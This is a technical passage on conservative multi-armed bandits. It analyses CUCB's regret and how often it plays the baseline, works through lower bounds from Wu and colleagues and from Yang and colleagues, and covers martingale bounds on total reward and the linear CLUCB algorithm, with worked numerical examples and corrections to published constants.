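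## How estimation slack becomes baseline plays and regret

Each baseline play adds Δ_0 to the regret, so the regret from the safety test depends on how many baseline plays the learner makes. Wu and colleagues bound this number, T_0, by analyzing only the last round in which the test fails.

### The last failed test

Suppose that every confidence interval contains its arm's true mean and that some arm is better than the baseline. (If none is, Δ_0 is zero and baseline plays add no regret.) The upper end of the best arm's interval is then above μ_0, so the UCB rule never proposes the baseline. The learner therefore plays the baseline only when a safety test fails, and its last baseline play comes at the last failed test.

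Call the round of that test τ, and let T_i be the number of plays of arm i before it. Then τ = T_0 + T_1 + … + T_K + 1, and the lower bound ξ_τ is negative. Putting this count into the formula for ξ_τ and moving the baseline's terms to one side gives

αμ_0 T_0 < (1−α)μ_0 − λ_J + Σ T_i ((1−α)μ_0 − λ_i),

where Σ runs over all arms except the baseline. The left side is the amount that baseline plays have added to the budget. The right side is the amount that exploration would have used up, counting the proposed play, if every arm were only as good as its lower bound.

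The exact test has true means in place of the lower bounds. Write a_i = (1−α)μ_0 − μ_i for the amount by which one play of arm i reduces the budget, which is negative if the play adds to it. At the last failed exact test,

αμ_0 T_0 < a_J + Σ a_i T_i.

Baseline plays then only have to cover what exploration has really lost, plus the cost of one more play, which is at most 1.

With confidence bounds, the learner also has to cover the slack. An arm's lower bound is one interval width below its observed average, and the average can itself be one width below the true mean. The lower bound can therefore be as low as μ_i − 2√(L/T_i), where L now stands for ψ(n), the largest value of the width function in n rounds. Over T_i plays the slack can reach 2√(L T_i), so

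αμ_0 T_0 < 1 + Σ [a_i T_i + 2√(L T_i)].

If the average happens to equal the true mean, the slack is only half as large.

Wu and colleagues' proof uses √(L T_i) where valid confidence intervals guarantee only 2√(L T_i), because it replaces λ_i with μ_i − √(L/T_i). That replacement allows for the distance between the lower bound and the sample average but not for the error in the average. Some constants in the published theorem are therefore too small, but the order of the bound doesn't change. The preprint and the conference version both contain this step. The proof in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, which covers the linear version of the algorithm, uses the doubled width.

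A cruder limit on T_0 holds however wide the confidence intervals are. An exploratory play reduces ξ by at most (1−α)μ_0 and a baseline play raises it by αμ_0, so the learner never needs more than (1−α)/α baseline plays per exploratory play. At α = 0.1 that is nine, so CUCB explores in at least about a tenth of its rounds.

### From baseline plays to the regret theorem

To get a number from the inequality, we need a limit on how often the learner plays each arm. CUCB plays a non-baseline arm only when the UCB rule selects it, so the usual UCB limit still holds, and a suboptimal arm gets at most 4L/Δ_i² + 1 plays.

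For an arm with a mean below (1−α)μ_0, both parts of the bracket are positive. The real losses are at most about 4L/Δ_i, because a_i = Δ_i − Δ_0 − αμ_0 is smaller than Δ_i. The slack is also at most about 4L/Δ_i, so the two add up to at most 8L/Δ_i + 2, where the 2 covers rounding.

An arm with a mean above (1−α)μ_0 adds |a_i| to the true budget each time the learner plays it, so it can cause baseline plays only through estimation slack. Its bracket, 2√(L T_i) − |a_i| T_i, rises to a peak of L/|a_i| after L/a_i² plays and becomes negative after 4L/a_i² plays. From then on, the arm helps the learner pass the test even in the worst case.

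Adding up the arms, dividing by αμ_0 and multiplying by Δ_0 gives the extra regret. With the corrected constant, the regret theorem (Theorem 2 in the paper) says that with probability at least 1−δ, the regret after n rounds is at most

Σ (4L/Δ_i + Δ_i) + 2(K+1)Δ_0/(αμ_0) + (8L/(αμ_0)) Σ Δ_0/max{Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i}.

The published version has a 6 instead of the 8. The first sum, over suboptimal arms only, is UCB's ordinary regret. The remaining terms are the regret from baseline plays.

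Each ratio in the last sum is at most 2, because Δ_i and Δ_0 − Δ_i add up to Δ_0, so at least one of them is at least half of Δ_0. The extra regret is therefore of order KL/(αμ_0) whatever the gaps are. UCB's part is at most of order √(nKL), and adding the two gives the bound √(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0), which compares well with BudgetFirst's over long runs.

### Which arms cause the baseline plays

The next table applies these limits to single arms with various means, using a baseline of 0.5, a best arm of 0.6 and α = 0.1. The best arm has no limit on its plays, so its row shows the point where its contribution peaks. The table omits small constants.

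| Arm's mean | Plays | Real loss of budget | Largest slack | Baseline plays to cover both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16L | 5.6L | 8L | 272L |
| 0.3 | 44L | 6.7L | 13.3L | 400L |
| 0.4 | 100L | 5L | 20L | 500L |
| 0.47 | 237L | −4.7L | 30.8L | 520L |
| 0.6 | 44L | −6.7L | 13.3L | 133L |

For arms well below the baseline, the real loss and the slack are of the same order. For an arm of mean 0.1, the real loss is nearly as large as the worst-case slack, and an exact test would save less than 60% of the baseline plays in that row. For an arm of mean 0.4, the slack is four times the real loss.

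The arm with mean 0.47 causes the most baseline plays, even though playing it never risks violating the constraint. It is close enough to the best arm that UCB needs many plays to rule it out, and slack accumulates over all of them. Each play of a very bad arm loses a lot of reward, but the learner soon stops playing it.

In every row, the slack is at least as large as the real loss. This holds in general for suboptimal arms played up to their limit, because the ratio of real loss to largest slack is then a_i/Δ_i, which is less than 1. The ratio approaches 1 only when Δ_0 + αμ_0 is small compared with Δ_i, meaning that the baseline's gap and the allowance are both much smaller than the arm's gap.

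### Counting the arms together

These limits treat each arm separately, as the theorem does, so gains from good arms never offset the slack on bad ones, even though the test adds everything into one total. The proof in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* handles all exploratory plays together, and the same idea gives a simpler limit for separate arms.

Suppose the learner has made m exploratory plays before the last failed test. Because a_i = Δ_i − (Δ_0 + αμ_0), the real budget loss from these plays is their regret minus m(Δ_0 + αμ_0). Their regret is at most 2√(KLm) + K, by the usual UCB argument, and their total slack is at most 2√(KLm). Therefore

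αμ_0 T_0 < K + 1 + 4√(KLm) − m(Δ_0 + αμ_0).

The square root grows more slowly than m, so the right side has a maximum, which is K + 1 + 4KL/(Δ_0 + αμ_0). Leaving aside the small constants, the number of baseline plays is at most

4KL / (αμ_0 (Δ_0 + αμ_0)).

With the exact test, the slack disappears and 4√(KLm) becomes 2√(KLm), so the maximum falls to a quarter of its value, KL/(Δ_0 + αμ_0). This kind of analysis can therefore show only that estimation multiplies the limit on baseline plays by four. The order stays the same because the exact test can also need many baseline plays when there are many bad arms and the only good one is barely better than the baseline. On an easier set of arms, the number of baseline plays under the two tests can differ by far more than a factor of four, as the example at the end of this section shows.

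For a fixed δ, CUCB, like the linear algorithm, stops playing the baseline after a number of exploratory plays that doesn't depend on n, the length of the run. No arm has more than m plays at the last failed test, so L = ψ(m) is enough, and the inequality above then fails for every m beyond some value that doesn't depend on n. The extra regret in Wu and colleagues' bound grows with n because they chose L = ψ(n). *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* proves that the linear algorithm plays the baseline only a finite number of times, and presents this as an improvement on their result. (The last line of that proof limits the number of baseline plays multiplied by α and the baseline's lowest reward. The printed Theorem 5 leaves out this multiplier, so its limit is too small.) If the learner sets δ = 1/n to meet the constraint in expectation, δ brings the logarithm of n back into the bounds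 for both algorithms.

### What the parameters do

The allowed loss α has the strongest effect. Halving it halves what each baseline play adds to the budget, which at least doubles the limit on T_0. When Δ_0 is small compared with αμ_0, the limit nearly quadruples, because halving α also reduces how far exploratory plays can exceed the required reward.

In Remark 3, Wu and colleagues let α shrink as the run length n grows. If α = n^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1, the worst-case extra regret is of order n^a, ignoring logarithmic factors. At α = 1/√n, this extra regret grows about as fast as UCB's worst-case regret, and for smaller α it grows faster. If α is of order 1/n, the total allowance for the run, αμ_0 n, is a constant, so the learner can lose only a fixed amount however long it plays.

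They add that a small α need not increase regret much if the baseline is close to optimal and the other arms are clearly bad, because the learner soon discards the bad arms and loses little while playing the baseline. If the baseline gap is of order n^(−b₀) and the smallest nonzero gap among the other arms is of order n^(−b), they give an extra regret of order n^(a + min{0, b−b₀}).

This formula leaves out the best arm. The best arm's gap is zero, so its ratio in the theorem is Δ_0/Δ_0 = 1, and the extra regret in the theorem never falls below 6L/(αμ_0), however good the baseline is. With a baseline of 0.5, a best arm of 0.51, three arms of 0.31 and α = 0.1, the three bad arms contribute 0.05 each to the sum of ratios, and the best arm contributes 1. The learner still has to gather enough data on the best arm, which is only slightly better than the baseline, and slack builds up while it does.

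The combined limit shows when their intuition is right. Multiplied by Δ_0, it gives an extra regret of at most

(4KL/(αμ_0)) × Δ_0/(Δ_0 + αμ_0).

The second factor is small when the baseline's gap, Δ_0, is small compared with αμ_0. In the example the factor is 1/6, and the extra regret is at most about 53L, compared with a bound of 138L from the published theorem. If Δ_0 is larger than αμ_0, the factor is more than 1/2 and a good baseline no longer helps much, even if every other bad arm is easy to recognise.

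The baseline's mean μ_0 matters mainly through the product αμ_0, which is how much each baseline play adds to the budget, so a baseline that earns little also adds little. The theorem overstates this effect when μ_0 is close to zero. With μ_0 = 0.01 and α = 0.1, 1/(αμ_0) is 1,000, but an exploratory play reduces the budget by at most 0.009, and nine baseline plays make up for that.

The error probability δ enters through L. The limit on baseline plays, T_0, is proportional to L, while the interval width for a fixed number of plays is proportional to the square root of L. Widening the intervals by some factor therefore multiplies the limit by the square of that factor. In the running example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the limit by about 60%.

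### The running example in numbers

For the five arms of the running example, with α = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1/n, the narrower width function gives an L of about 18.1. The corrected theorem then limits the regret to about 8,300 and the number of baseline plays to about 72,000. Neither limit is useful for a run of 10,000 rounds, because no learner's regret can exceed 2,000 and the baseline can't be played more than 10,000 times. The regret bound is smaller than the loss from always playing the baseline only once n reaches just under 100,000. Garcelon and colleagues warn that using worst-case arguments to rank algorithms can mislead, and a bound this loose is a poor guide to what CUCB does early on.

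The figures below come from calculations with CUCB's formulas, not from simulations. They assume that every arm's observed average equals its true mean, which no real run would match exactly.

Suppose first that the learner explores the four alternatives equally often. One play of each changes the true budget by 0.15 − 3 × 0.05 = 0, so the exact test hardly intervenes. The confidence-bound test requires nine baseline plays for each exploratory play until the better arm's lower bound turns positive. That takes 48 plays of the better arm with the narrower width function and 142 with the simple one. By then the learner has made 192 exploratory plays and 1,728 baseline plays with the narrower function, or 568 and 5,112 with the simple one.

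The UCB rule wouldn't keep exploring the arms evenly, because the better arm's higher average raises the upper end of its confidence interval. The rule keeps the arms' upper ends equal, apart from rounding, so the three poor arms have only about 27 plays each when the better arm has 48. This lowers the number of baseline plays, and the calculation can also continue to the end of the run.

| | Narrower width | Simple width |
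|---|---|---|
| Plays of the better arm before its lower bound is positive | 48 | 142 |
| Baseline plays by then, exploring evenly | 1,728 | 5,112 |
| Baseline plays by then, following the UCB rule | 1,150 | 3,270 |
| Baseline plays in 10,000 rounds, following the UCB rule | 3,450 | 8,500 |

With the narrower width, the learner fails its last test at about round 4,500 and never plays the baseline again. With the simple width, it is still playing the baseline at round 10,000. Both versions run the same algorithm and have the same safety guarantee.

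About two-thirds of the 3,450 baseline plays come after the better arm's lower bound has turned positive. An arm counts against the budget in the test until its lower bound reaches 0.45, and meanwhile the poor arms keep adding slack. At the last failed test, the better arm has about 630 plays and each poor arm about 129. Exploration has added 75 to the true budget and the baseline plays have added about 172, for a total of about 247. That is enough for nearly 5,000 more plays of a poor arm, but the slack is slightly larger than the true budget, so the learner's lower bound on the budget is still just below zero.

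These baseline plays add less regret per round than early exploration does. The simulations in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* show this for linear rewards, with 100 actions and the tenth-best as the baseline. In the first part of each run, the conservative algorithm's regret per round stays flat at the baseline's level, well below that of unconstrained linear UCB, which tries some very poor actions. The conservative algorithm's regret per round starts to approach that of linear UCB only after this phase, which lasts longer for smaller α.

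Each baseline play adds regret by delaying the rest of learning by one round. The learner therefore loses a round at the end of the run, when it would almost always have played the best arm. With the narrower width, the idealised learner has a regret of about 505 after 10,000 rounds, of which 345 comes from baseline plays and 160 from poor arms. With the exact test, its regret would be about 176, nearly all from poor arms, which it would have played slightly more often because it would have reached a later stage of exploration by round 10,000.

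## How much of the cost no learner can avoid

The bounds so far limit how much regret CUCB can incur. To find out how much of that regret is avoidable, we need a lower bound, an amount of regret that every safe learner must incur on at least one set of arms.

One small part of the cost is easy to calculate. In the running example, any learner that meets the high-probability constraint on every set of arms must, with probability at least 1−δ, start with nine baseline plays, which add 0.9 to the regret. To see why, suppose a learner tries a new arm before round 10 with probability greater than δ. Until then it has seen only baseline rewards, so it would be just as likely to do this if every new arm had mean zero. In that case the play would break the constraint, which allows a play that earns nothing only after nine baseline plays. At α = 0.01, the learner must start with 99 baseline plays,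 which add 9.9.

### The worst-case lower bound

Wu and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 9 in their paper). Fix the run length n, the allowed loss α and the baseline's mean μ_0, and let the other K arms have any means between 0 and 1, with normal noise of variance 1. Take any learner whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1−α)μ_0 n, whatever those means are. For at least one choice of means, its expected regret is then at least

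max{ K/((16e+8)αμ_0), √(Kn)/√(16e+8) },

where e ≈ 2.718, so 16e+8 ≈ 51.5. Call K/((16e+8)αμ_0) the constraint term and √(Kn)/√(16e+8) the exploration term. The exploration term doesn't contain α, and learners without a safety constraint face a bound of the same order.

The theorem requires both μ_0 and 1−μ_0 to be at least max{1/(2√α), √(e+1/2)} × √(K/n). This leaves room for arms somewhat better and somewhat worse than the baseline. With K = 4, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, any μ_0 between about 0.04 and 0.96 qualifies.

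The constraint term is larger than the exploration term when that term exceeds αμ_0 n, the total amount the learner may lose over the run. With K = 4, μ_0 = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the exploration term is 27.9, so the constraint term is larger only when α is below about 0.0056.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares two environments, each a set of mean rewards. In the poor environment, every alternative has mean μ_0 − Δ, so the baseline is the best arm. The good environment is identical except that one alternative, arm i, has mean μ_0 + Δ. A learner can tell the two apart only by playing arm i.

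With K = 4, μ_0 = 0.5, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the learner may lose αμ_0 n = 5 over the whole run, and the constraint term is about 155. For this case, Wu and colleagues set Δ = K/(4αμ_0 n), which is 0.2. The alternatives then have mean 0.3 in the poor environment, and arm i has mean 0.7 in the good one. Suppose some safe learner had expected regret of at most 155 in every environment.

1. In the poor environment, each play of an alternative loses 0.2 compared with the baseline. The constraint limits the expected loss to 5, so the learner makes at most 25 such plays on average. The probability that it plays arm i more than 50 times is therefore at most 1/2.
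2. In the good environment, every round spent on another arm adds at least 0.2 to the regret. To keep its regret to 155, the learner must play arm i in all but about 780 rounds on average. The probability that it plays arm i at most 50 times is then below 0.08.
3. Playing arm i at most 50 times therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 in one environment and less than 0.08 in the other. Only rewards from arm i can produce this difference. Relative entropy measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for telling two distributions apart. Here it is 2Δ² = 0.08 per play, and the learner needs a total of more than 1/2. So it must play arm i more than 6.25 times on average in the poor environment.
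4. Any of the four alternatives could be the good one, so the same requirement applies to each. Together they need more than 25 plays in the poor environment, which would lose more than 5 and break the constraint.

No such learner exists, so every safe learner has a regret of at least about 155 in some environment.

The constraint term arises because the limit on losses keeps the learner from exploring enough to find small improvements. Distinguishing K arms at a gap of Δ takes at least K/(4Δ²) plays, which lose K/(4Δ) if all the arms are poor. A learner that may lose only αμ_0 n over n rounds therefore can't reliably detect improvements smaller than about K/(4αμ_0 n). Missing an improvement of that size for n rounds adds K/(4αμ_0) to the regret, which doesn't depend on n. The more careful proof gives about a thirteenth of this amount.

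When α is larger, the constraint no longer limits exploration enough to matter, so the proof instead uses the assumed regret bound to limit the plays of arm i in the poor environment. The same steps then give the exploration term.

### What near-optimal means

CUCB's regret bound has order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0), which matches the lower bound up to constants and the logarithmic factor L. Wu and colleagues call CUCB nearly optimal in the sense that no other algorithm can improve the order of its worst-case regret by more than a logarithmic factor.

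The lower bound also covers learners with an easier task than CUCB's. Knowing the baseline's mean, μ_0, doesn't help a learner, because it is the same in every environment. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves a result that almost implies the theorem, but its learner doesn't know μ_0. The theorem also applies the constraint only after the final round. CUCB enforces it in every round, and its worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the bound, so doing so raises the worst-case regret by at most that factor.

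Two problems with worst-case bounds of the same order can still lead to very different regret on ordinary arms. Wu and colleagues also ran Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, which they tuned to meet the constraint only in the final round. Because it could explore early, it had a significant advantage over CUCB, which must meet the constraint in every round.

The logarithm of n in CUCB's constraint penalty may be avoidable. Du and colleagues prove a bound on expected regret in which the part due to the constraint doesn't depend on the run length, although their constraint applies to received rewards.

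The theorem gives no lower bound for an algorithm with the exact test, because the third step of the proof assumes that the learner's behaviour depends on the environment only through the rewards it has seen. In the example above, the exact test accepts arm i in round 1 if its mean is 0.7 and rejects it if its mean is 0.3. A learner that could use the test's results to choose arms would find the good arm without observing any rewards. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how much of the difference between CUCB and its oracle version a better learner could remove.

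### The room between the bounds

The next table gives the values of the bounds for K = 4, μ_0 = 0.5, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The upper bounds use δ = 1/n, the narrower width function and the arms of the running example.

| Quantity | Regret |
|---|---|
| Constraint term of the lower bound | 1.6 |
| Exploration term of the lower bound | 27.9 |
| Baseline plays in the idealised CUCB calculation | 345 |
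| Always playing the baseline | 1,000 |
| Upper bound on CUCB's penalty, counting the arms together | 3,900 |
| Upper bound on CUCB's penalty, published theorem | 5,400 |
| Upper bound on CUCB's penalty, corrected theorem | 7,300 |

The corrected upper bound is about 4,700 times the constraint term. This ratio is the product of a factor of 18 from the logarithm, 51 from the constant in the lower bound, and about 5 from the constants and gaps in the upper bound. The description "optimal up to a logarithmic factor" covers only the factor of 18.

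At α = 0.1, the theorem doesn't show that the constraint adds any regret. Under its conditions, the constraint term can exceed the exploration term only if α is below 1/(4e+2), or about 0.078, no matter how long the run is. The theorem therefore gives the fictional company Zonlex, which allows a 10% loss, the same lower bound as it would at α = 1. The opening argument about nine baseline plays gives only 0.9, but it applies directly to the running example.

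The constants also depend on the noise. A reward of 0 or 1 with a mean near 0.5 has a variance of about 1/4, so each observation provides about four times as much information as under the theorem's noise model. The same argument would give a constraint term about a quarter as large.

### A bound that includes the baseline's gap

Wu and colleagues' constraint term doesn't depend on how good the baseline is. In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds that do. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the results are:

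| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | √(Kn) + K/(αμ_0) | √(Kn) + K/(αμ_0) |
| Yang and colleagues | √(Kn) + KΔ_0/(αμ_0(αμ_0+Δ_0)) | √(Kn) + KΔ_0/(αμ_0(αμ_0+Δ_0)) |

The two penalties differ by a factor of Δ_0/(αμ_0+Δ_0), which is 2/3 in the running example. When the baseline is nearly the best arm, the penalty almost disappears from both of Yang and colleagues' bounds.

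To prove the lower bound, they remove the baseline plays from a conservative learner's run. What remains is an ordinary bandit algorithm, and known results give an environment in which its regret after m plays is at least ξ√m, where ξ is proportional to √K. As in the previous section, the budget lost in those m plays is their regret minus m(Δ_0 + αμ_0), so it is at least

ξ√m − m(Δ_0 + αμ_0).

This expression peaks at ξ²/(4(Δ_0 + αμ_0)). The learner has to offset that loss by playing the baseline, and each baseline play offsets αμ_0. Multiplying the number of baseline plays by Δ_0 gives the penalty. A learner can't avoid the penalty by exploring less, because in a long run it would then play the baseline even more often.

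The argument turns any lower bound for unconstrained learning into one for conservative learning, so researchers don't have to construct a new hard environment for each type of problem. Yang and colleagues use it to prove the first lower bound for conservative linear bandits, which has the same order as the known upper bounds.

Their bound has an extra factor that Wu and colleagues' lacks. This factor is always below 1, but it exceeds 0.9 in the environments that produce Wu and colleagues' constraint term, because the baseline's gap there is at least 12.9 times αμ_0. The two results therefore nearly agree in those environments, and the newer one also covers baselines closer to the best arm.

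The lower bound's constants are even less informative. With the textbook value that Yang and colleagues cite, ξ = √(K−1)/27, the bound stays below one exploratory play in the running example. The textbook result requires at least K−1 plays, which limits the argument to cases where Δ_0 + αμ_0 is at most 1/54. The argument therefore does not cover the running example, where this sum is 0.15.

The upper bound uses the same calculation with the largest possible regret in place of the smallest. It has the same form as the limit in the previous section that counts all arms together. Yang and colleagues prove it for an algorithm they call LCBCE, which for separate arms makes the same safety test as CUCB. The improvement over Wu and colleagues' bound therefore comes from the analysis. (The printed pseudocode for LCBCE has an error in the test and would play the baseline forever, but the condition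 in the text is correct.)

This calculation also shows that BudgetFirst builds up far more budget than it needs, because exploration's largest possible drain on the budget comes long before round n. In the running example with a million rounds, a learner that knew Δ_0 would need about 12,500 baseline plays before exploring, compared with BudgetFirst's 387,000. A learner that didn't know Δ_0 could plan for the worst case, Δ_0 = 0, and would need about 37,500. A learner can therefore avoid the multiplied regret in Wu and colleagues' analysis of BudgetFirst even if it never tests individual plays.

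### Lower bounds for particular arms

Both lower bounds describe the worst environment of a given kind. An instance-dependent lower bound would give the least regret that a safe learner can achieve on a particular set of arms, provided it also does well on others. Wu and colleagues left such a bound for future work, and Yang and colleagues list problem-dependent bounds as an open question. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published one for the conservative constraint. The literature review in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) covers conservative exploration in detail and mentions none.

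Results for related constraints come close to answering this question. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) gives an instance-dependent lower bound on regret for learners that choose sets of items and must keep the variance of each set below a limit. The paper separates the regret due to poor choices from the regret due to checking safety, and its upper bounds match the lower bounds up to factors that depend on the size of the sets. But the variance limit applies to each choice separately, so a learner can't build up a budget by playing safely first, as it can in a conservative bandit.

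*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies learners that may lose only a constant amount compared with a baseline that chooses its actions at random. If p is the baseline's smallest probability of choosing an action, the learner's worst-case regret must be at least of order √(n/p). The reason is similar to the one behind Wu and colleagues' theorem. A learner that can't detect a slightly better action has to keep playing the one it knows. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the baseline never tries some actions, limiting the loss to order log n can force a regret of order n/log n. Wu and colleagues' constraint term gives the same rate when αμ_0 n is of order log n.

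The usual instance-dependent bounds for bandits may be unsuitable for measuring the effect of the conservative constraint. They describe how fast regret must grow with log n over very long runs, but Du and colleagues show that a constraint can add an amount of regret that doesn't grow with n. The usual bound could then be the same with and without the constraint. Measuring the unavoidable extra regret on the running example would require a lower bound that holds for runs of a fixed, moderate length, when the learner is still building its budget.

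## Tighter bounds on the reward already earned

The lower bounds leave a lot of room to improve on CUCB. The slack on past plays is the obvious place to start, because it causes most of the baseline plays in the opening rounds of the running example. Much of this slack comes from adding up a separate lower confidence bound for each arm.

CUCB's sum is safe even if every arm's average is too high by a full interval width at the same time, which is much less likely than an error that large on one arm. The constraint applies only to the total reward, where an arm that has returned more than its mean partly offsets an arm that has returned less.

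Suppose the learner plays four arms 100 times each, and a single reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The total reward then has a standard deviation of 5 for each arm and 10 for all four together. Adding a separate allowance for each arm gives a combined allowance as large as if the standard deviation for all four were 20.

### One bound for the whole sum

Garcelon and colleagues replace the sum of lower bounds with the reward that the learner has received, minus a single allowance for noise. Let S be the number of non-baseline plays so far and R the total reward received from them. The proposed arm J passes the test if

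μ_0 T_0 + R − W(S) + λ_J − (1−α) μ_0 t ≥ 0,

where W(S) = σ√(2Sℓ) + (2/3)ℓ, ℓ = log(3S²/δ) and σ² limits the variance of the noise. Their revised algorithms, CUCB2 for separate arms and CLUCB2 for linear rewards, combine this test with a different choice of arm.

R also equals the sum over arms of each arm's average reward times its number of plays, so both tests start from R but subtract different amounts. CUCB subtracts √(L T_i) for every arm i, except where it raises a negative lower bound to zero, while the revised test subtracts W(S) once.

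The difference between R and the true total is the sum of the noise in S rewards. Inequalities for independent samples don't apply directly, because the learner uses earlier rewards to choose later arms. But whichever arm it chooses, the noise in the next reward averages zero given everything that has happened so far. If r_s is the reward in round s and m_s the mean of the arm played, then X_s = r_s − m_s satisfies

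E[X_s | everything before reward s] = 0.

A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and its running sum is a martingale.

A small example shows why the sum is easier to handle than an arm's average. An arm pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the learner plays it a second time only if the first play paid 1. Half the time the learner stops with an average of 0. Otherwise its average is 0.75 in expectation, so the expected average is 0.375, below the true mean of 0.5. The total noise, which is the sum of each reward minus the true mean, is zero in expectation because it is −0.5 when the learner stops after one play and +0.5 in expectation when it continues.

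W(S) comes from Freedman's inequality for martingales, which requires that no X_s exceeds a fixed limit, here 1, and that each X_s has variance at most σ² given the past. Garcelon and colleagues instead assume subgaussian noise, which can be unbounded, as normal noise is, so the inequality they cite doesn't cover all the noise they allow. Their formula is still safe, because a Hoeffding-type bound for martingales with subgaussian noise gives σ√(2Sℓ) without the second term. By a union bound over all S, the probability that R is ever too high by more than this is at most about 0.55δ.

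Rewards between 0 and 1 meet both conditions with σ = 1/2, and their bound doesn't need the second term. Freedman's inequality is worth using, despite its extra term, when the variance is known to be much smaller. If no page design can get clicks from more than 1% of visitors, σ is about 0.1 and the main term of W(S) falls to a fifth of its size. The 1% limit has to hold for every arm the learner might try, including arms it has never played.

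### How much slack the total bound removes

To compare the two tests, give them the same logarithmic factor L and leave out the small second term of W(S). The slack is then √L (√T_1 + … + √T_K) for the separate bounds and √(LS) for the total. The ratio between them depends only on how the learner has divided its plays. It is √K if all K arms have equal numbers of plays and approaches 1 if one arm has nearly all of them. With four arms and L = 18:

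| Plays of the four arms | Slack, separate bounds | Slack, total bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 each | 268 | 134 | 2.00 |
| 630 and three times 129 | 251 | 135 | 1.86 |
| 9,700 and three times 100 | 545 | 424 | 1.28 |
| 9,997 and three times 1 | 437 | 424 | 1.03 |

The second row shows the running example at CUCB's last failed test. The advantage there is close to its maximum of 2 because the learner is still exploring all the arms. By the time one arm dominates, the learner has usually stopped failing tests, so the slack no longer hurts its performance.

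The total bound also improves the limit on baseline plays that counts all arms together. After m exploratory plays, the regret from those plays is at most about 2√(KLm). Separate bounds can add an equal amount of slack, while the total bound adds at most 2√(Lm). The factor 2 in this slack allows for the received total itself being too low. Repeating the earlier calculation with the smaller slack replaces the factor 4K in the limit with (√K + 1)². The limit on baseline plays is then L/(αμ_0(Δ_0 + αμ_0)) times the following numbers.

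| Number of arms K | Separate bounds | Total bound | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 25 | 100 | 36 | 25 |
| 100 | 400 | 121 | 100 |

The total bound removes 93% of the difference between CUCB's limit and the exact test's limit with 100 arms, and 58% with four. The order in K doesn't change, because real losses from exploration already produce a term proportional to K.

On the running example, the earlier idealised calculation gives a larger saving than these limits suggest. If every average equals its true mean and the total bound uses the narrower width function, the learner needs about 1,380 baseline plays instead of 3,450. It fails its last test at about round 2,000 instead of 4,500, and the regret from baseline plays falls from 345 to 138. W(S) as printed, with σ = 1/2 and δ = 1/10,000, gives about 1,300 baseline plays. All these figures assume ideal conditions, and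 a later section reports simulations with the exact test as a reference.

### When separate bounds are tighter

Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their test is always tighter. One reason is that their ℓ contains 2 log S, because they use a union bound over every possible S, while CUCB's narrower width function contains only a double logarithm of the number of plays. This smaller term can make up for the less efficient addition of separate bounds. For example, with noise of variance 1, δ = 1/10,000 and the third division of plays in the first table (9,700, 100, 100 and 100), the separate bounds subtract 769 once the missing factor of 2 is restored in CUCB's width, while W(S) is 777.

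The other reason matters in the first rounds. CUCB never counts an arm at less than zero, but the printed test of CLUCB2 applies this floor only to the proposed arm, not to R − W(S). Before the first exploratory play, R is zero but the second term of W(S) is 6.9 when δ = 1/10,000. In the running example, a learner that followed the formula literally would play the baseline 147 times before exploring, instead of nine. After one exploratory play with a reward of 0.6, the required number of baseline plays would be 189 instead of 18.

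Setting the lower bound on the total past reward to zero whenever it is negative removes this problem. Garcelon and colleagues do this in a variant of their algorithm that checks the constraint only at intervals. With this floor, the learner needs no more baseline plays than CUCB in the opening rounds. If it explores evenly, R exceeds W(S) after about 98 exploratory plays, and the received rewards then start to count in the test.

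A learner can use both methods and take the larger of the two lower bounds, which is valid whenever both are. Either bound can fail, however, and the probabilities of failure add up. To keep the overall probability at δ, the learner can compute the arms' intervals with δ/2 and W(S) with δ/2. This adds log 2, or about 0.69, to ℓ. After 1,000 exploratory plays ℓ is about 24, so the main term of W(S) grows by less than 2%.

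CUCB2 needs the same adjustment even though it uses only the total bound for past plays. Its test still contains λ_J, so safety depends on both the intervals and the martingale bound. Garcelon and colleagues allow each a failure probability of δ and state that the final guarantee holds with probability 1−δ, but the two failure probabilities add up to 2δ. Cheng also takes the larger of two bounds but doesn't have to divide δ, because both bounds follow from a single confidence set.

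### Linear rewards and CLUCB

Learning about each action separately is wasteful when there are many. A linear bandit describes each action by a vector φ of d known features and assumes that the action's mean reward is ⟨θ*, φ⟩, the sum of the features weighted by an unknown vector θ*. Each observed reward then gives information about every action with similar features. A bandit with K separate arms is the special case in which each arm has its own feature and d = K.

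CLUCB, or Conservative Linear UCB, is the algorithm that *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* proposes for this model. It fits an estimate θ̂ to the rewards from its m exploratory plays by regularised least squares. Instead of one interval per arm, it keeps one confidence set for θ*:

all θ with √((θ−θ̂)ᵀ V (θ−θ̂)) ≤ β,

where V = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over those plays. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, short in directions where the learner has a lot of data and long where it has little. Its size is set by

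β = σ√(d log((1 + (m+1)D²/λ)/δ)) + √λ B.

λ is the regularisation parameter, and D and B are upper bounds on the lengths of the feature vectors and θ*, respectively. If the noise is subgaussian given the past, then with probability at least 1−δ the ellipsoid contains θ* in every round.

The algorithm proposes the action with the highest possible reward for any θ in the ellipsoid. To test it, let z be the sum of the feature vectors of all past exploratory plays and the proposed one. CLUCB adds the smallest value of ⟨θ, z⟩ in the ellipsoid to the known reward from baseline plays, and plays the action if the result is at least (1−α) times the baseline's total. The smallest value has a simple formula:

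⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

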